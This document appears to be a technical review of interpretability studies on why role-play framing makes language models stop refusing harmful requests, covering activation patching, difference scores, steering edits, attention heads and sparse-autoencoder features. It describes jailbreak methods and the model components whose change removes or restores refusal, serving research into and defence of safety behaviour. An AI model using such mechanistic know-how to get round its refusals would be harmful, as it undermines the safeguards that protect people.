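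Hu and colleagues made this kind of harmful–harmless map for 40 pairs, using windows of three layers. Patching the harmful word caused refusals even in early layers. Patching the tokens immediately after it had little effect in early layers but the strongest effect in the middle ones. At later tokens, the effect appeared in progressively deeper layers, forming a diagonal band across the map. The effect weakened along this band and partly recovered at the last token.

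Hu and colleagues infer that the model constructs the refusal just after it reads the harmful word. The map shows that states at that point can cause refusal, but they acknowledge that their patches provide evidence of sufficiency and do not fully identify the components necessary for refusal. A fictional frame could also alter the process at a different point.

### An unexpected site in Llama 2

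The harmful–harmless experiments in *Refusal mechanisms* (2023) show why it is useful to include template tokens in a sweep. They covered every layer and token of the prompt and measured the logit of "Sorry" minus the logit of "Sure".

As expected, early patches at the object's position replaced the harmless object with the dangerous one, and late patches at the last token replaced the model's prediction directly. But patches in layers 5 to 15 also had a strong effect at the first token of the marker that closes the user's instruction, where a patch made the model refuse to explain how to make a pie. This token is the same in all the prompts and is unrelated to harm. The model can already read the whole request at this position, which may be why information about harm collects there. When the experimenters patched individual components, they traced most of the effect to attention heads in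 layers 5 to 10.

Preliminary tests with other prompt formats gave similar results. Llama 2 is an old model and its template differs from current ones, so these layer numbers are not a guide to where refusal arises in current models. The site is broadly similar to the one Hu and colleagues found in newer models, since both lie shortly after the harmful content and before the last token. Patching only the last token would have missed this site.

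### When a patch has no effect

A patch may have no effect even if the model uses the information it copies, for example because the patch is applied too early or too late. In Rana's experiment, patches at the answer's starting position changed the probability of the forbidden word by less than 0.01 in layers 0 to 17. The ban clearly influenced the model's answers, but later layers could still read it from other tokens. Early patches at the last answer-start token can fail for the same reason, while patches at the request tokens can fail because they come too late.

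Refusal may also depend on small contributions from many layers. In an example from the section on measuring refusal, D was +4 in the plain run and −3 in the framed run. Suppose 14 layers each contributed 0.5 to this gap of 7 at the last token. Restoring one layer's output would raise D from −3 to −2.5, an effect of only 0.07, and the model would still answer. Removing one layer's output would lower D from +4 to +3.5, and the model would still refuse. The number of refusals would not change in either direction, even though the 14 layers together account for the entire gap.

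Patching the residual stream after the last of these layers would replace all 14 contributions at once. If this had a large effect but patching each layer individually had a small one, that would suggest the contributions are spread across the layers.

Redundancy is harder to detect. Suppose a removing patch replaces the refusal signal at the last token after layer 12. If the request tokens still carry information about harm, an attention head in layer 14 can read it and write the signal again. The patch would then have no effect, even though the model had been using the state it replaced. Patching the request and answer-start tokens together, or patching several layers, makes this recovery less likely.

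A null result from patching one token at one layer rules out very little. It is more informative if patching whole spans and several layers also has no effect in either direction, and if the same code finds a strong effect where one must exist, such as at the last token after the final layer.

### The frame remains readable during the reply

A patch on the prompt does not remove the frame. The model processes the prompt once and stores keys and values for every token in every layer, which the reply tokens can then attend to. A patch at the answer-start tokens changes those tokens' keys and values in the layers above the patch. The keys and values of the persona, scenario and closing instructions stay the same, so the model can still attend to them as it generates each token. Chowdhury and colleagues' interventions at the answer-start tokens also leave the framed prompt in place.

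In the extreme case, a patch after the final layer sets the model's prediction for the first word but changes no stored keys or values. If the plain reply begins with "I", the patched reply will too. But the model then predicts the second word from the framed prompt and that "I", so it can continue with either an answer or a refusal.

Hu and colleagues saw a similar problem. Some of their patches made the model begin a reply with "I'm", as in "I'm sorry", but then continue with "happy". This may partly explain why they found weaker effects at the last token than just after the harmful word. They counted complete refusals, and a late patch at the last token has little influence after the first word.

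The two directions also leave different text in the context. After a restoring patch, the model can still attend to the whole frame as it writes, so its reply may start with a refusal and then turn into compliance. After a removing patch, the context contains the plain request without a frame, so the reply may start by complying and then turn into a refusal. Unequal effects in the two directions could come from this difference rather than from an AND or OR circuit. Comparing the directions by the logit difference at the first token reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, because the layers above the patch can still attend to the unpatched tokens before the model writes anything.

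## Where plain and role-play requests diverge inside the model

Chowdhury and colleagues compared replies and also examined the models' internal states to find where framed requests diverge from plain ones. They worked mainly with averages over many requests. They measured how strongly the states separate harmful requests from their benign counterparts, both at the request tokens and at the answer-start tokens. Then they edited the answer-start states to see whether refusal returned.

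*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that hidden states at the last token of an instruction cluster by whether the instruction is harmful, while those at the last token of the chat template that follows cluster by whether the model refuses. The template tokens also seem to affect refusal, since Llama 3 8B refused 96.0% of harmful instructions with them and 58.9% without them. A fictional frame might therefore weaken refusal at the end of the prompt while leaving the model's representation of harm at the request intact, which is a reason to compare the two positions.

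### A score for how much of the difference survives

At a given layer, average the states at the request tokens over the plain harmful requests, then subtract the same average over their plain benign counterparts. The result is a vector r, the harmful–benign difference without a frame. Repeating this with the framed versions gives a second vector, d. The score is the projection of d onto r, as a fraction of r's length:

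score = (d · r) / (r · r)

A score of 1 means harmful and benign requests are as far apart along r inside the frame as outside it. A score of 0 means they are no longer separated along r, and a negative score means the separation has reversed. The same calculation at the answer-start tokens uses the r and d measured there. Chowdhury and colleagues call the score at the request "harmfulness retention" and the score at the answer start "refusal transfer". Those names depend on an interpretation of the vectors, so "request score" and "answer-start score" are safer.

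In an invented example, each state has only two entries. At the request tokens, r is (3, 4) and d is (0, 5), so the request score is (0 × 3 + 5 × 4)/(9 + 16) = 20/25, or 0.8. At the answer-start tokens, r is (6, 8) and d is (2, 0), so the answer-start score is 12/100, or 0.12.

A score can fall because the difference has become shorter or because it points another way. The two causes multiply:

score = (length of d / length of r) × cosine of the angle between them

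At the request tokens in the example, both vectors have length 5 and the cosine between them is 0.8, so the whole loss comes from the change of direction. At the answer start, the length drops from 10 to 2 and the cosine is 0.6, so the length ratio times the cosine is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12.

### Strong at the request, weak at the answer start

The scores below are averages over the last quarter of each model's layers. As before, the frame removed the refusal in the reversed group but not in the retained group.

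| Benchmark and model | Request, reversed | Request, retained | Answer start, reversed | Answer start, retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, Llama | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| AdvBench, Gemma | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| AdvBench, Qwen2.5 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| AdvBench, Qwen3 | 0.76 | none | 0.07 | none |
| HarmBench, Llama | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| HarmBench, Gemma | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
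| HarmBench, Qwen2.5 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| HarmBench, Qwen3 | 0.88 | none | 0.09 | none |

The request score differs little between the two groups. In Gemma and Qwen2.5, it is slightly higher for the requests that the model stopped refusing. The answer-start score is 0.15 to 0.21 lower in the reversed group in every comparison.

Most of the loss at the answer start comes from the difference getting shorter. In the reversed AdvBench groups, the difference at the request kept 88% to 99% of its length in plain requests, with a cosine of about 0.82. At the answer start, it kept only 17% to 29% of its length, with a cosine between 0.29 and 0.53. Shrinkage also separates the groups more reliably than direction does. The reversed group lost a larger share of its length in all 20 combinations of model, benchmark and frame that contained both groups, but its cosine was lower in only 13.

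Each group in the table has its own r, so the gap could have come from the plain prompts rather than the framed ones. Chowdhury and colleagues checked this by estimating a single r for each model and benchmark from a separate set of requests. They also left out frames with fewer than 5, 10 or 20 retained requests. The gap at the answer start was between 0.22 and 0.45 in all 18 comparisons, and every 95% interval excluded zero. However, the comparisons share many requests, and with a minimum of ten retained requests, Gemma's result comes only from the historical frame.

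Refusal doesn't seem to stop at a fixed score. In Llama, the HarmBench requests whose refusals the historical frame reversed had an average answer-start score of 0.41, while the AdvBench requests that Llama still refused inside the red-team frame averaged only 0.38.

### A larger model, a reasoning mode and generated frames

The red-team frame was much less effective on Llama-3.1-70B than on the 8B version. Harmful compliance on AdvBench rose from 2.5% to 34.2%, and the model still refused 64.8% of the framed requests, so its retained group is far larger than most of those in the smaller models. For requests that went from refusal to harmful compliance, the request score was 0.74 and the answer-start score was 0.07. For those it still refused, the scores were 0.78 and 0.17. These scores are averages over all layers, so they aren't directly comparable with the late-layer scores, but the pattern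 is the same.

Turning on Qwen3's thinking mode made little difference to its behaviour. On a subset of 257 AdvBench requests, it complied harmfully with 91.1% of the framed requests, against 97.4% with thinking off. Over the full benchmarks, the answer-start score moved from 0.067 to 0.072 on AdvBench and from 0.091 to 0.009 on HarmBench. On AdvBench, the score was low for different reasons in the two modes. With thinking on, the harmful–benign difference kept more of its length (38% instead of 20%) but was closer to perpendicular to the plain difference (a cosine of 0.14 instead of 0.29). The measurement is taken before the model writes any reasoning, so it can't show whether reasoning helps the model recognise the danger again.

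Chowdhury and colleagues also tried automatically generated role-play prompts modelled on GUARD, a published attack method. On Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5, at least one of three candidate prompts turned refusal into harmful compliance for 46% to 62% of the 50 requests tested on each model. Across all layers, the successful prompts had request scores of 0.88 to 0.94 and answer-start scores of 0.05 to 0.09, so the pattern is not limited to the four hand-written frames.

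### How much of the pattern is built in

A high request score doesn't by itself show that the model recognises the harm, because the way transformers work partly guarantees a high score. Closing instructions can't change the states of the request tokens before them. If a frame consisted only of closing instructions, and the prompts were otherwise identical, the request score would be exactly 1 however well the frame worked. Only the answer-start score could fall, because the answer-start tokens can read those instructions. This complicates the kind of account Chowdhury and colleagues favour, in which the model recognises the harm but the frame stops this recognition from reaching the answer. They call the pattern "safety-relay attenuation".

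The persona, and the part of the scenario that precedes the request, can affect the request tokens. The scores of 0.75 to 0.88 suggest that they do, but modestly. (In Llama and the Qwen models, some of the change could also come from the system message that only the plain prompts had.)

A harmful request and its benign counterpart use different words, and a frame of this kind leaves those words unchanged. Some of the harmful–benign difference at the request must therefore reflect vocabulary, so a request score of 0.8 doesn't mean that the model has kept 80% of its judgement that the request is harmful. Chowdhury and colleagues likewise caution that the lengths of these average differences don't measure how much information about harm is still recoverable.

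The answer-start score has the opposite weakness, because it partly reflects the reply itself. In the last quarter of the layers, the states just before the reply are closely related to how it will begin. The model is about to refuse one request and answer the other in a plain pair, but to answer both in a reversed pair inside the frame, so the reversed pair's states should be more alike whatever caused the change. In Llama, the score covers layers 24 to 31, whereas the edits that restored refusal worked best at layers 10 to 13. The late scores may largely measure the effects of a decision the model made earlier.

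That can't be the whole explanation, because the answer-start score also fell to between 0.26 and 0.40 in the retained group, where the model still refused the harmful request inside the frame. Well over half of the difference seen between harmful and benign prompts without the frame had disappeared. The frame evidently makes the two kinds of prompt look more alike at the answer start even when the model still refuses.

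Chowdhury and colleagues accept the architectural objection and say that their comparison describes how the difference varies with position but does not isolate a failure to pass information between positions. To establish such a failure, an experiment would have to show that refusal of the plain request depends on a particular route from the request tokens to the start of the answer, and that the fictional frame interferes with that route.

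*HARC* (2026) tracks separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and reports that other jailbreaks affect them differently. While the model processes the prompt, DAN, a well-known role-play attack, suppresses refusal and leaves harmfulness intact, much as in the role-play study. PAIR, in which another model keeps rewriting the request, turns harmfulness negative and activates refusal. CodeAttack, which disguises the request as a programming task, suppresses both. Of the three, only DAN leaves the request's wording unchanged, which fits the suspicion that unchanged wording accounts for some of the preserved harmfulness. Under DAN and PAIR, both signals also return strongly once the reply is under way, too late to change its course.

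### Adding the missing difference back

Chowdhury and colleagues edited the answer-start states to test whether these affect the reply, which scores can't show. They calculated r − d, the part of the harmful–benign difference that the frame had removed, and added a multiple of it to every answer-start token of the framed harmful request at one layer. They call this edit a repair. In the two-entry example, r − d = (6, 8) − (2, 0) = (4, 8).

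With the best layer and strength for each frame, the repair raised Llama's refusal rate to 100% in all four frames on both benchmarks. Gemma's rate reached 92% to 100% on AdvBench and 76% to 94% on HarmBench. Qwen2.5 refused at least 94% of the requests in three frames but only 71% to 72% in the academic one. Qwen3's results on AdvBench varied widely by frame. The repair raised refusal by 100.0 percentage points in the historical frame and 99.2 in the red-team frame, but by only 0.2 in the military frame, even though the search covered every layer.

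The researchers used the same requests to build the edits, choose the layers and strengths, and measure the effect. A search over dozens of layers and several strengths tends to find a setting that suits those requests well, so the figures show what the edit could achieve at best and don't estimate how often it would work on new requests.

The repair also does more than undo the frame, because the best settings added 1.5 to 3 times the missing difference. In the example, adding 1.5 times (4, 8) would change d from (2, 0) to (8, 12) and raise the answer-start score from 0.12 to 1.44. Harmful and benign requests would then be further apart than they were without a frame.

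Also, when d is small, r − d is almost equal to r. In the example, the cosine between (4, 8) and (6, 8) is 0.98. Adding the missing difference is then much like adding the ordinary refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues had already shown can make models refuse harmless requests. The repair is good evidence that the answer-start states can trigger refusal despite the frame, but weaker evidence that the model complied because it lost this particular difference.

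The reverse edit removed the component along r from each answer-start state on plain requests. This eliminated most refusals in Llama and Qwen2.5, somewhat fewer in Gemma and far fewer in Qwen3. So in Qwen3, r could restore nearly every refusal in some frames, but the model still refused most plain requests without it. Qwen3 may have other routes to refusal, which would explain this result, but the two edits aren't exact opposites and needn't have equal effects in any model.

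### Average shifts on requests held in reserve

Chowdhury and colleagues ran a more demanding test on 258 AdvBench pairs that they had set aside, with the layers and strengths already fixed. This time they tried to undo the effect of one segment of the frame, by shifting each framed request's answer-start states towards the average for harmful prompts without that segment. They did this in the military and red-team frames, at two layers per model. The average changes in refusal, in percentage points, were:

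| Segments in the prompt | Effect the shift opposes | Llama | Gemma | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario and closing instructions | Scenario | +59.2 | +74.6 | +36.1 | +13.9 |
| Scenario and closing instructions | Closing instructions | +33.1 | +31.9 | +6.9 | +37.5 |
| All three | Scenario | +18.8 | +79.9 | +14.0 | +0.2 |
| All three | Closing instructions | +1.4 | +13.0 | +3.0 | +0.5 |
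| All three | Persona | +4.4 | +21.1 | +0.4 | +0.8 |

Without the persona, shifting the states towards the scenario-free average restored some refusal in all four models, raising the rate by 13.9 to 74.6 points. Harmful compliance fell by similar amounts, so the edited models were mostly refusing rather than writing worse answers. These requests played no part in designing the edit, so they provide much better evidence than the repair results did that the scenario's effect on the answer-start states influences the reply.

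With the complete frame, the same kind of shift did much less in every model except Gemma. The persona and closing instructions may be enough to keep the model answering after the scenario's average effect is gone. The scenario may also influence the reply by another path, since the reply tokens can still attend to it.

The averages hide large differences between frames and layers. In Llama, the shift against the scenario raised refusal in the military frame by 33.7 points at layer 12 and by 96.9 points at layer 13. In Qwen2.5, it raised refusal by more than 60 points at both layers in the military frame, but by only 2.7 and 17.1 points in the red-team frame. Qwen3's average increase of 13.9 points comes almost entirely from one of its four conditions, where refusal rose by 49.2 points, compared with at most 3.9 in the others.

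In Gemma, the shift opposing the closing instructions at layer 21 raised refusal by 73.3 points in the red-team frame but backfired in the military frame, where it lowered refusal by 18.6 points. The published confidence intervals are narrow (56.5 to 61.9 points for Llama's scenario result), but they account only for the choice of requests, not for how the result would change with another frame or layer.

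The shifts also affected benign requests. In Gemma, the shift against the scenario raised refusal of the benign counterparts by 87.4 points, more than it raised refusal of the harmful requests.

### Where the edit works and what it resembles

Chowdhury and colleagues ran related tests on Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5, using directions built from the differences between harmful and benign requests. For the complete frame, they took this difference inside the frame and subtracted the same difference in a rearranged prompt, which kept the persona, task and rules but put the request last. They built the scenario direction from a similar comparison. They estimated both directions on half of the requests, then subtracted them from the models' states at the start of the answer for the other half. This raised refusal from 0.6% to 78.6% for the complete frame and from 44.1% to 81.2% for the scenario.

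Applying the same edits to the last five request tokens raised refusal by only 1.8 and 2.9 points, compared with 75.1 and 35.4 at the answer start. This fits the idea that the two kinds of prompt diverge near the end, but the comparison favors the answer start. The directions came from answer-start states and need not have the same meaning at the request. The edits also acted in the middle layers, when later tokens could already have attended to the request in many earlier layers. Patching in the request's own states from the plain prompt, at an early layer, would be a better test.

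Directions estimated from the other three frames still raised refusal by 43.8 points for the complete frame and 24.7 for the scenario. The frames therefore seem to share something, and much of it looks like ordinary refusal. The two edits had cosines of 0.70 and 0.59 with the plain harmful–benign difference at the start of the answer. In a follow-up with fixed settings, the complete-frame edit raised refusal by 42.5 points, and the part of it along the plain difference alone raised it by 38.3. For the scenario, the figures were 27.7 and 25.3. The rest of the scenario edit had a noticeable effect in Qwen2.5, a modest one in Gemma and almost none in Llama.

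So there is little sign of a separate "fiction" mechanism that works the same way across these models. However, the follow-up reused the evaluation requests, and an edit along the refusal direction can raise refusal without reversing the changes through which the fictional frame lowered it.

### Average shifts are not patches

These edits all use averages over many requests, whereas a restoring patch uses the same request's state. The results can differ because a frame doesn't necessarily change every request's state in the same way.

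In an invented example, the model's states at the start of its answers to two requests are (1, 2) and (3, 0) with the fictional scenario, and (2, 6) and (6, 2) without it. The averages are (2, 1) and (4, 4), so the average shift is (2, 3). Adding this shift to the states with the scenario gives (3, 5) and (5, 3), whereas a patch would insert the states the model reached without the scenario, (2, 6) and (6, 2). The shift could fail on a request that the scenario affects in an unusual way. It could also succeed where a patch would fail, because averaging brings out what the requests have in common and the experimenter can then multiply the shift to make it stronger.

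Chowdhury and colleagues replaced whole states request by request only to choose layers for later tests, and they report no effect sizes for this step. Their published request-by-request results are for the outputs of attention blocks, MLPs and individual heads in Llama. The study therefore does not show how often a model would refuse a role-play request if its states at the start of the answer were replaced with those from the plain version of the request.

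The closest evidence comes from Kumar and Ahuja, whose LOCA edits are specific to each request. In Llama, an average of six to eight single-feature changes in early layers was enough to recover the first word of the original refusal. Gemma 3 needed about nine, and they worked only from layer 36 onwards. The first word doesn't determine whether the model refuses, but Llama's early-layer result suggests that the middle-layer answer-start states may not be the only place where an edit can undo a jailbreak.

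## Narrowing the effect to attention heads, feed-forward outputs and features

Patching the residual stream replaces a token's entire activation at one layer, so it can show where refusal returns but not which part of the model is responsible. To narrow this down, researchers can copy only what a single component, such as an attention head or an MLP, adds to the stream. They can also copy only the stream's value along a single direction, chosen because it corresponds to a feature that people may be able to interpret.

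### Replacing what one component adds

Suppose a layer's MLP adds the vector o to a token's residual stream in the framed run and o_plain in the plain run. Patching the MLP's output changes the stream from h to

h + (o_plain − o).

Patching a component adds the difference between its outputs in the two runs to the stream and leaves in place everything that other components have added. Each attention head produces a short vector z, which a weight matrix W converts into the head's contribution to the stream, so patching the head adds W(z_plain − z), where z_plain is the head's vector in the plain run. Patching a component that produces the same output in both runs therefore has no effect, even if the component is important for refusal.

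Chowdhury and colleagues patched components in Llama-3.1-8B at the answer-start tokens, using AdvBench requests and the red-team frame. Whole-state patches had already pointed them to eight of the model's 32 layers (10 to 15, 27 and 28). They then narrowed the search:

1. On 128 requests, they replaced the attention output and the MLP output of each of these layers separately.
2. Where replacing the attention output had an effect, they tested its heads one at a time on 32 requests.
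3. They replaced the most influential heads together.
4. They fixed their choices and repeated the test on another 128 requests, then on the 258 reserved ones.

One comparison in the initial screening patched activations from the plain request into the complete frame, which makes it a true restoring patch. Replacing the attention output of layer 12 cut harmful compliance by 46.1 percentage points and raised refusal by 48.4. Replacing the MLP output of layer 13 cut compliance by 26.6 points and raised refusal by 28.9, while layers 27 and 28 had almost no effect. The most effective single head reduced harmful compliance by only 18.8 points. Chowdhury and colleagues didn't repeat this comparison on the later sets of requests, so it remains exploratory.

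They focused instead on two narrower comparisons without the persona. In both, the destination prompt contained the scenario and the closing instructions. The source prompt lacked the scenario in one comparison and the closing instructions in the other.

The screening showed that components can have opposite effects. Replacing the layer-15 attention output with its scenario-absent version reduced harmful compliance by 35.9 points, but doing the same to the layer-12 MLP increased it by 30.5. A component's effect also depended on which segment was missing from the source. Replacing the layer-15 attention output restored refusal when the source lacked the scenario, but raised harmful compliance by 23.4 points when the source lacked the closing instructions.

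Heads within a single attention block also seem to oppose each other. Replacing three heads in layer 15 reduced harmful compliance by 46.9, 31.2 and 18.8 points individually and by 81.2 points together, while replacing all the heads in that layer reduced it by only 50.0. Replacing the remaining heads presumably increased compliance. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reported a comparable result in reasoning models, where a small fraction of heads reduced refusal. Testing only whole attention blocks could therefore underestimate the effects of individual heads.

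### Effects on the reserved requests

The table gives the changes on the 258 reserved requests, in percentage points. The outputs come from the prompt without the segment in the restoring direction, and from the prompt with it in the reverse direction.

| Segment | Component | Restoring: harmful compliance | Restoring: refusal | Reverse: harmful compliance | Reverse: refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
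| Scenario | Three heads, layer 15 | −56.2 | +62.8 | +20.5 | −20.5 |
| Scenario | All attention, layer 15 | −37.2 | +43.4 | +10.9 | −10.9 |
| Scenario | MLP, layer 13 | −23.3 | +27.9 | +7.0 | −7.0 |
| Closing instructions | MLP, layer 10 | −33.3 | +39.1 | +10.9 | −12.0 |
| Closing instructions | Three heads, layer 12 | −29.5 | +35.3 | +1.2 | −1.2 |
| Closing instructions | All attention, layer 12 | −23.6 | +29.1 | +14.7 | −15.5 |

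Refusal rose by at least as much as harmful compliance fell, so these patches restored refusals rather than just degrading the answers. Patching random groups of heads that excluded the selected ones did not reproduce the reductions.

The effect of the three scenario heads fell from 81.2 points on the 32 requests used to find them to 56.2 on the reserved ones. Some drop was likely, because Chowdhury and colleagues had picked the heads that worked best on the small set and had chosen its requests by how the model replied without a patch. The effect then remained stable, at 55.5 points on the 128 checking requests. However, at least 230 of the 258 reserved requests had appeared in earlier analyses that could have influenced which layers the researchers examined, so the reserved results aren't an independent test of the whole search. They do show that the effect persists with fixed heads.

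The reverse patches had much weaker effects. Under the scheme in the section on patch direction, this suggests that each component is one of several that can cause refusal. The three layer-12 heads are the clearest case. Patching them restored refusal in about a third of the requests but removed it in about one in a hundred.

Adding the persona to both prompts reversed this asymmetry. Patching the layer-10 MLP now reduced harmful compliance by only 11.2 points in the restoring direction but increased it by 28.7 points in the reverse direction. For the layer-13 MLP in the scenario comparison, the figures were 5.4 and 26.7 points. With the complete frame in place, undoing one component's change may reduce compliance only slightly because the rest of the frame still makes the model more likely to answer. A component can therefore be called sufficient or necessary for refusal only in a particular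 prompt, not in general.

The head patches barely affected refusal of benign requests. Replacing the three scenario heads raised it by 0.4 points, while the average shifts against the scenario raised it by 33.5 points in Llama. One likely reason is that a patch on a benign request uses that request's own outputs, while the average shift comes from harmful requests and adds the same vector to every prompt. But the benign replies were poor even before patching, so this result doesn't show that the patch preserves useful help.

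### What the heads respond to

The scenario heads might distinguish between carrying out an activity and analysing it. To test this, Chowdhury and colleagues wrote three pairs of instructions, with one instruction in each pair to act and the other to analyse, and inserted the same requests into each. The model refused every request under the instructions to act, but complied harmfully with 53.1% to 81.2% of them under the instructions to analyse.

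Copying the three heads' outputs from the action prompts into the analysis prompts reduced harmful compliance by 43.8 to 59.4 points, as the hypothesis predicts. But copying them between two differently worded analysis prompts also changed compliance, by −12.5 points in one case and +25.0 in another. Those changes should have been close to zero if the heads responded only to the distinction between acting and analysing. The heads are evidently sensitive to the instruction, but nobody has established which property of it they respond to.

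### Testing for a pathway

Two components can both affect refusal without forming a chain. If an earlier component A works through a later component B, then forcing B to keep its original output should cancel some of the effect of patching A. Chowdhury and colleagues tested this for the closing instructions, with the layer-10 MLP as A and the three layer-12 heads as B. The changes on 32 requests, in percentage points, were:

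| Patch | Harmful compliance | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| MLP alone | −40.6 | +43.8 |
| Three heads alone | −34.4 | +37.5 |
| MLP and heads together | −53.1 | +56.2 |
| MLP, with the three heads held at their original outputs | −40.6 | +43.8 |
| MLP, with random heads held at their original outputs | −34.4 | +37.5 |

Holding the selected heads fixed did not change the MLP's effect, so this test gave no evidence that the MLP works through them. The joint effect is smaller than the sum of the separate effects (75.0), which suggests that the MLP and heads partly duplicate each other. The limited number of harmful replies in the panel that could be converted might also explain the difference.

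The tests on the scenario heads were no more successful. Holding a later MLP in layer 15 at its original output cut the heads' effect from 40.6 points to 28.1, but holding a control MLP in layer 16 cut it by the same amount. With only 32 requests, each one accounts for about 3.1 points, so the tests could easily miss a modest dependency. The heads might also influence several later components at once, and if so, the others could still pass the effect on when one is blocked.

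These experiments therefore identify influential components but not a circuit. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) gives the usual definition, which treats the model as a graph whose nodes are the token embeddings, attention blocks and MLPs, with an edge from each node's output to the input of every later node. A circuit is a part of this graph that runs from the prompt to the output and is responsible for a particular behaviour. The role-play study identified several nodes but confirmed no edges. It also patched components only at the answer-start tokens, so it doesn't show how information about the scenario reaches the layer-15 heads.

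### Other searches for a refusal circuit

Most circuit studies of refusal compare harmful with harmless requests rather than plain with framed ones. Nguyen and colleagues used 256 pairs and narrowed their search in a similar order to the role-play study. They patched whole layers, used attribution patching to rank the components of the five most influential layers, and then ran exact patches on the MLPs and the five highest-ranked heads. They call a circuit "MLP-dominant" if its important components are mainly MLPs, and a search limited to attention heads would miss most of such a circuit.

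Much of the earlier work did concentrate on heads. *SafeSeek* (2026) summarises an influential method by Zhou and colleagues, which scores each head by how much the probability of refusal falls when that head is ablated:

score(head) = average over harmful requests of max(0, P(refusal) − P(refusal without the head)).

A greedy search then adds heads to a group one at a time to maximise the total score. By this measure, a small share of the heads accounted for much of the model's safety behaviour. The max(0, …) gives a score of zero to any head whose removal *increases* refusal, so the method can't find heads that work against refusal.

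*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* reached a different conclusion with Qwen2.5-1.5B, finding that no single head or attention layer was necessary for refusal. Some ablations made the model produce gibberish, which the phrase search counted as a failure to refuse. In a 14-billion-parameter model, only the first attention layer had a noticeable effect, and that layer is involved in processing all text. The experiments didn't cover MLPs. Although the studies used different models, the gibberish is a reason to read the replies before accepting that a head is responsible for refusal.

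He, Wang and colleagues, in *JailbreakScope* (2026), avoided ablation altogether and measured how much each component directly favours a refusing word over a complying one. If a component adds o to the stream at the last token, and u_refuse and u_comply are the vectors that the model uses to compute the two words' logits, then the component's score is

o · u_refuse − o · u_comply.

Researchers identified the attention heads that most strongly promote refusal and compliance in each of five models, then recorded both heads under seven kinds of jailbreak. One of these, DeepInception, uses a fictional scenario. On a scale where 1 is the refusal head's average score on openly harmful prompts, DeepInception reduced that head's score to 0.10 in Llama 2 7B and 0.11 in Llama 3 8B, but only to between 0.70 and 0.76 in the other three models. The compliance head remained active in all five, at 87% or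 more of its score on harmless prompts.

He et al. conclude that all seven attacks suppress refusal components, but two of the attacks left Llama 2 7B's refusal head essentially unchanged, at 0.9997. The score also counts only a component's direct contribution to the next word, so it would miss middle-layer components that influence refusal by changing what later layers compute. In Llama 2 7B, the high-scoring components appeared from about layer 20 onwards, much later than the heads and MLPs in the role-play study. Because the score involves no patching, it also can't show whether changing one of these heads' behavior would change the reply.

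### From components to features

Knowing that a head matters doesn't reveal what information it carries. A sparse autoencoder addresses this by approximating a residual state h as a sum of learned directions:

h ≈ b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + …

Here b is a fixed vector, each v is a feature's direction, and each f is that feature's strength, which is zero for most features on any given token. Researchers usually interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly, or by having a language model summarise them.

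Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025), in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, used such features to study what makes a model produce the refusal direction. In Gemma 2 2B, they measured how far the last token's state at layer 15 points along this direction, then calculated the gradient at layer 5, which shows how a small change there would affect this measurement. They scored each feature by multiplying the gradient by the feature's direction and adding up the results over the prompt's tokens. For a harmless question about hugging, the highest-scoring feature concerned sexual content. When they strengthened it, the model refused and objected to producing sexually explicit material. The method gave intelligible results on all three of their prompts, but they had written these by hand to lie near the border between refusal and compliance. They also warn that adding up the tokens' gradients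 may hide what individual tokens contribute.

In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) selected the features closest to the refusal direction in each layer, then used attribution patching to rank them by their estimated effect on the first word of the reply. Without the initial selection, the ranking often returned irrelevant features.

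They then classed features that mattered for every category of harmful request as refusal features, and those specific to certain categories as harm features. Suppressing the harm features reduced the activity of the refusal features by 48% in Gemma 2 2B and 51% in Llama, compared with 5% and 19% for much larger random sets of features. This supports the idea that recognising a particular harm activates a more general refusal signal.

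To see where jailbreaks interfere with this chain, Yeo and colleagues compared disguised requests from WildJailbreak with explicit versions of the same requests. Refusal features were 73% less active in Gemma and 40% less active in Llama when the disguise worked, but only 18% and 10% less active when it failed. When the disguise worked, harm features were 49% less active in Gemma but only 10% less active in Llama.

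They also tested suffixes that left the harmful request unchanged and added a phrase about its framing, in some cases describing it as fictional. The suffixes reduced refusal-feature activity by 72% in Gemma and 35% in Llama. In one Gemma example, the activity dropped sharply at the word that marked the text as fictional. Suppressing the harm features had little further effect after that word, perhaps because the suffix had already had much the same effect. This is the most direct feature-level evidence about fictional framing. However, the percentages also include suffixes with other framings, and a short suffix is much simpler than a full role-play.

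### Why a single ranking misses features

These methods rank all the features once, which assumes that each feature's effect is independent of the others. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, found that this assumption fails for refusal. They searched for small sets of features whose removal stopped a model refusing, then checked whether those features were active on the prompts. They found that 77 of the 110 features in Llama and 1,656 of the 2,538 in Gemma were inactive.

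When Prakash and colleagues left the inactive features out of the set, the intervention failed on many prompts where it had previously worked, even though removing an inactive feature should make no difference. They infer that the inactive features are backups, like the backup attention heads mentioned earlier. A ranking based on the undisturbed run can't detect these features.

A fictional frame creates a related problem, because the features that normally trigger refusal may be inactive in the framed run. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) points out that tracing the active parts of a circuit doesn't reveal why a refusal circuit failed to activate. It therefore scores features partly by how strongly an attack suppresses them. A patch from the plain run handles this case, since the source state shows how strong the missing signal would have been.

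### LOCA step by step

Kumar and Ahuja designed LOCA to find a short list of feature changes that makes a model refuse one particular jailbreak. It works on one layer at a time:

1. Run the original request, which the model refuses, and the jailbreak, which it answers. Save the states at the chosen layer and the probabilities of the first reply token, p_original and p_jailbreak. Match each jailbreak token to a token of the original request.
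2. Compute KL(p_original ‖ p_jailbreak), the divergence to reduce.
3. Calculate the gradient g of this divergence at every jailbreak token. For every token and every feature direction v, estimate how much a patch would change the divergence:

   estimated change = (g · v) × ((h_source − h) · v).

4. Choose the token and feature with the most negative estimate, and patch that token's state along v only.
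5. Rerun the rest of the model, recompute the divergence and all the gradients, and choose the next patch. Repeat up to 20 times.

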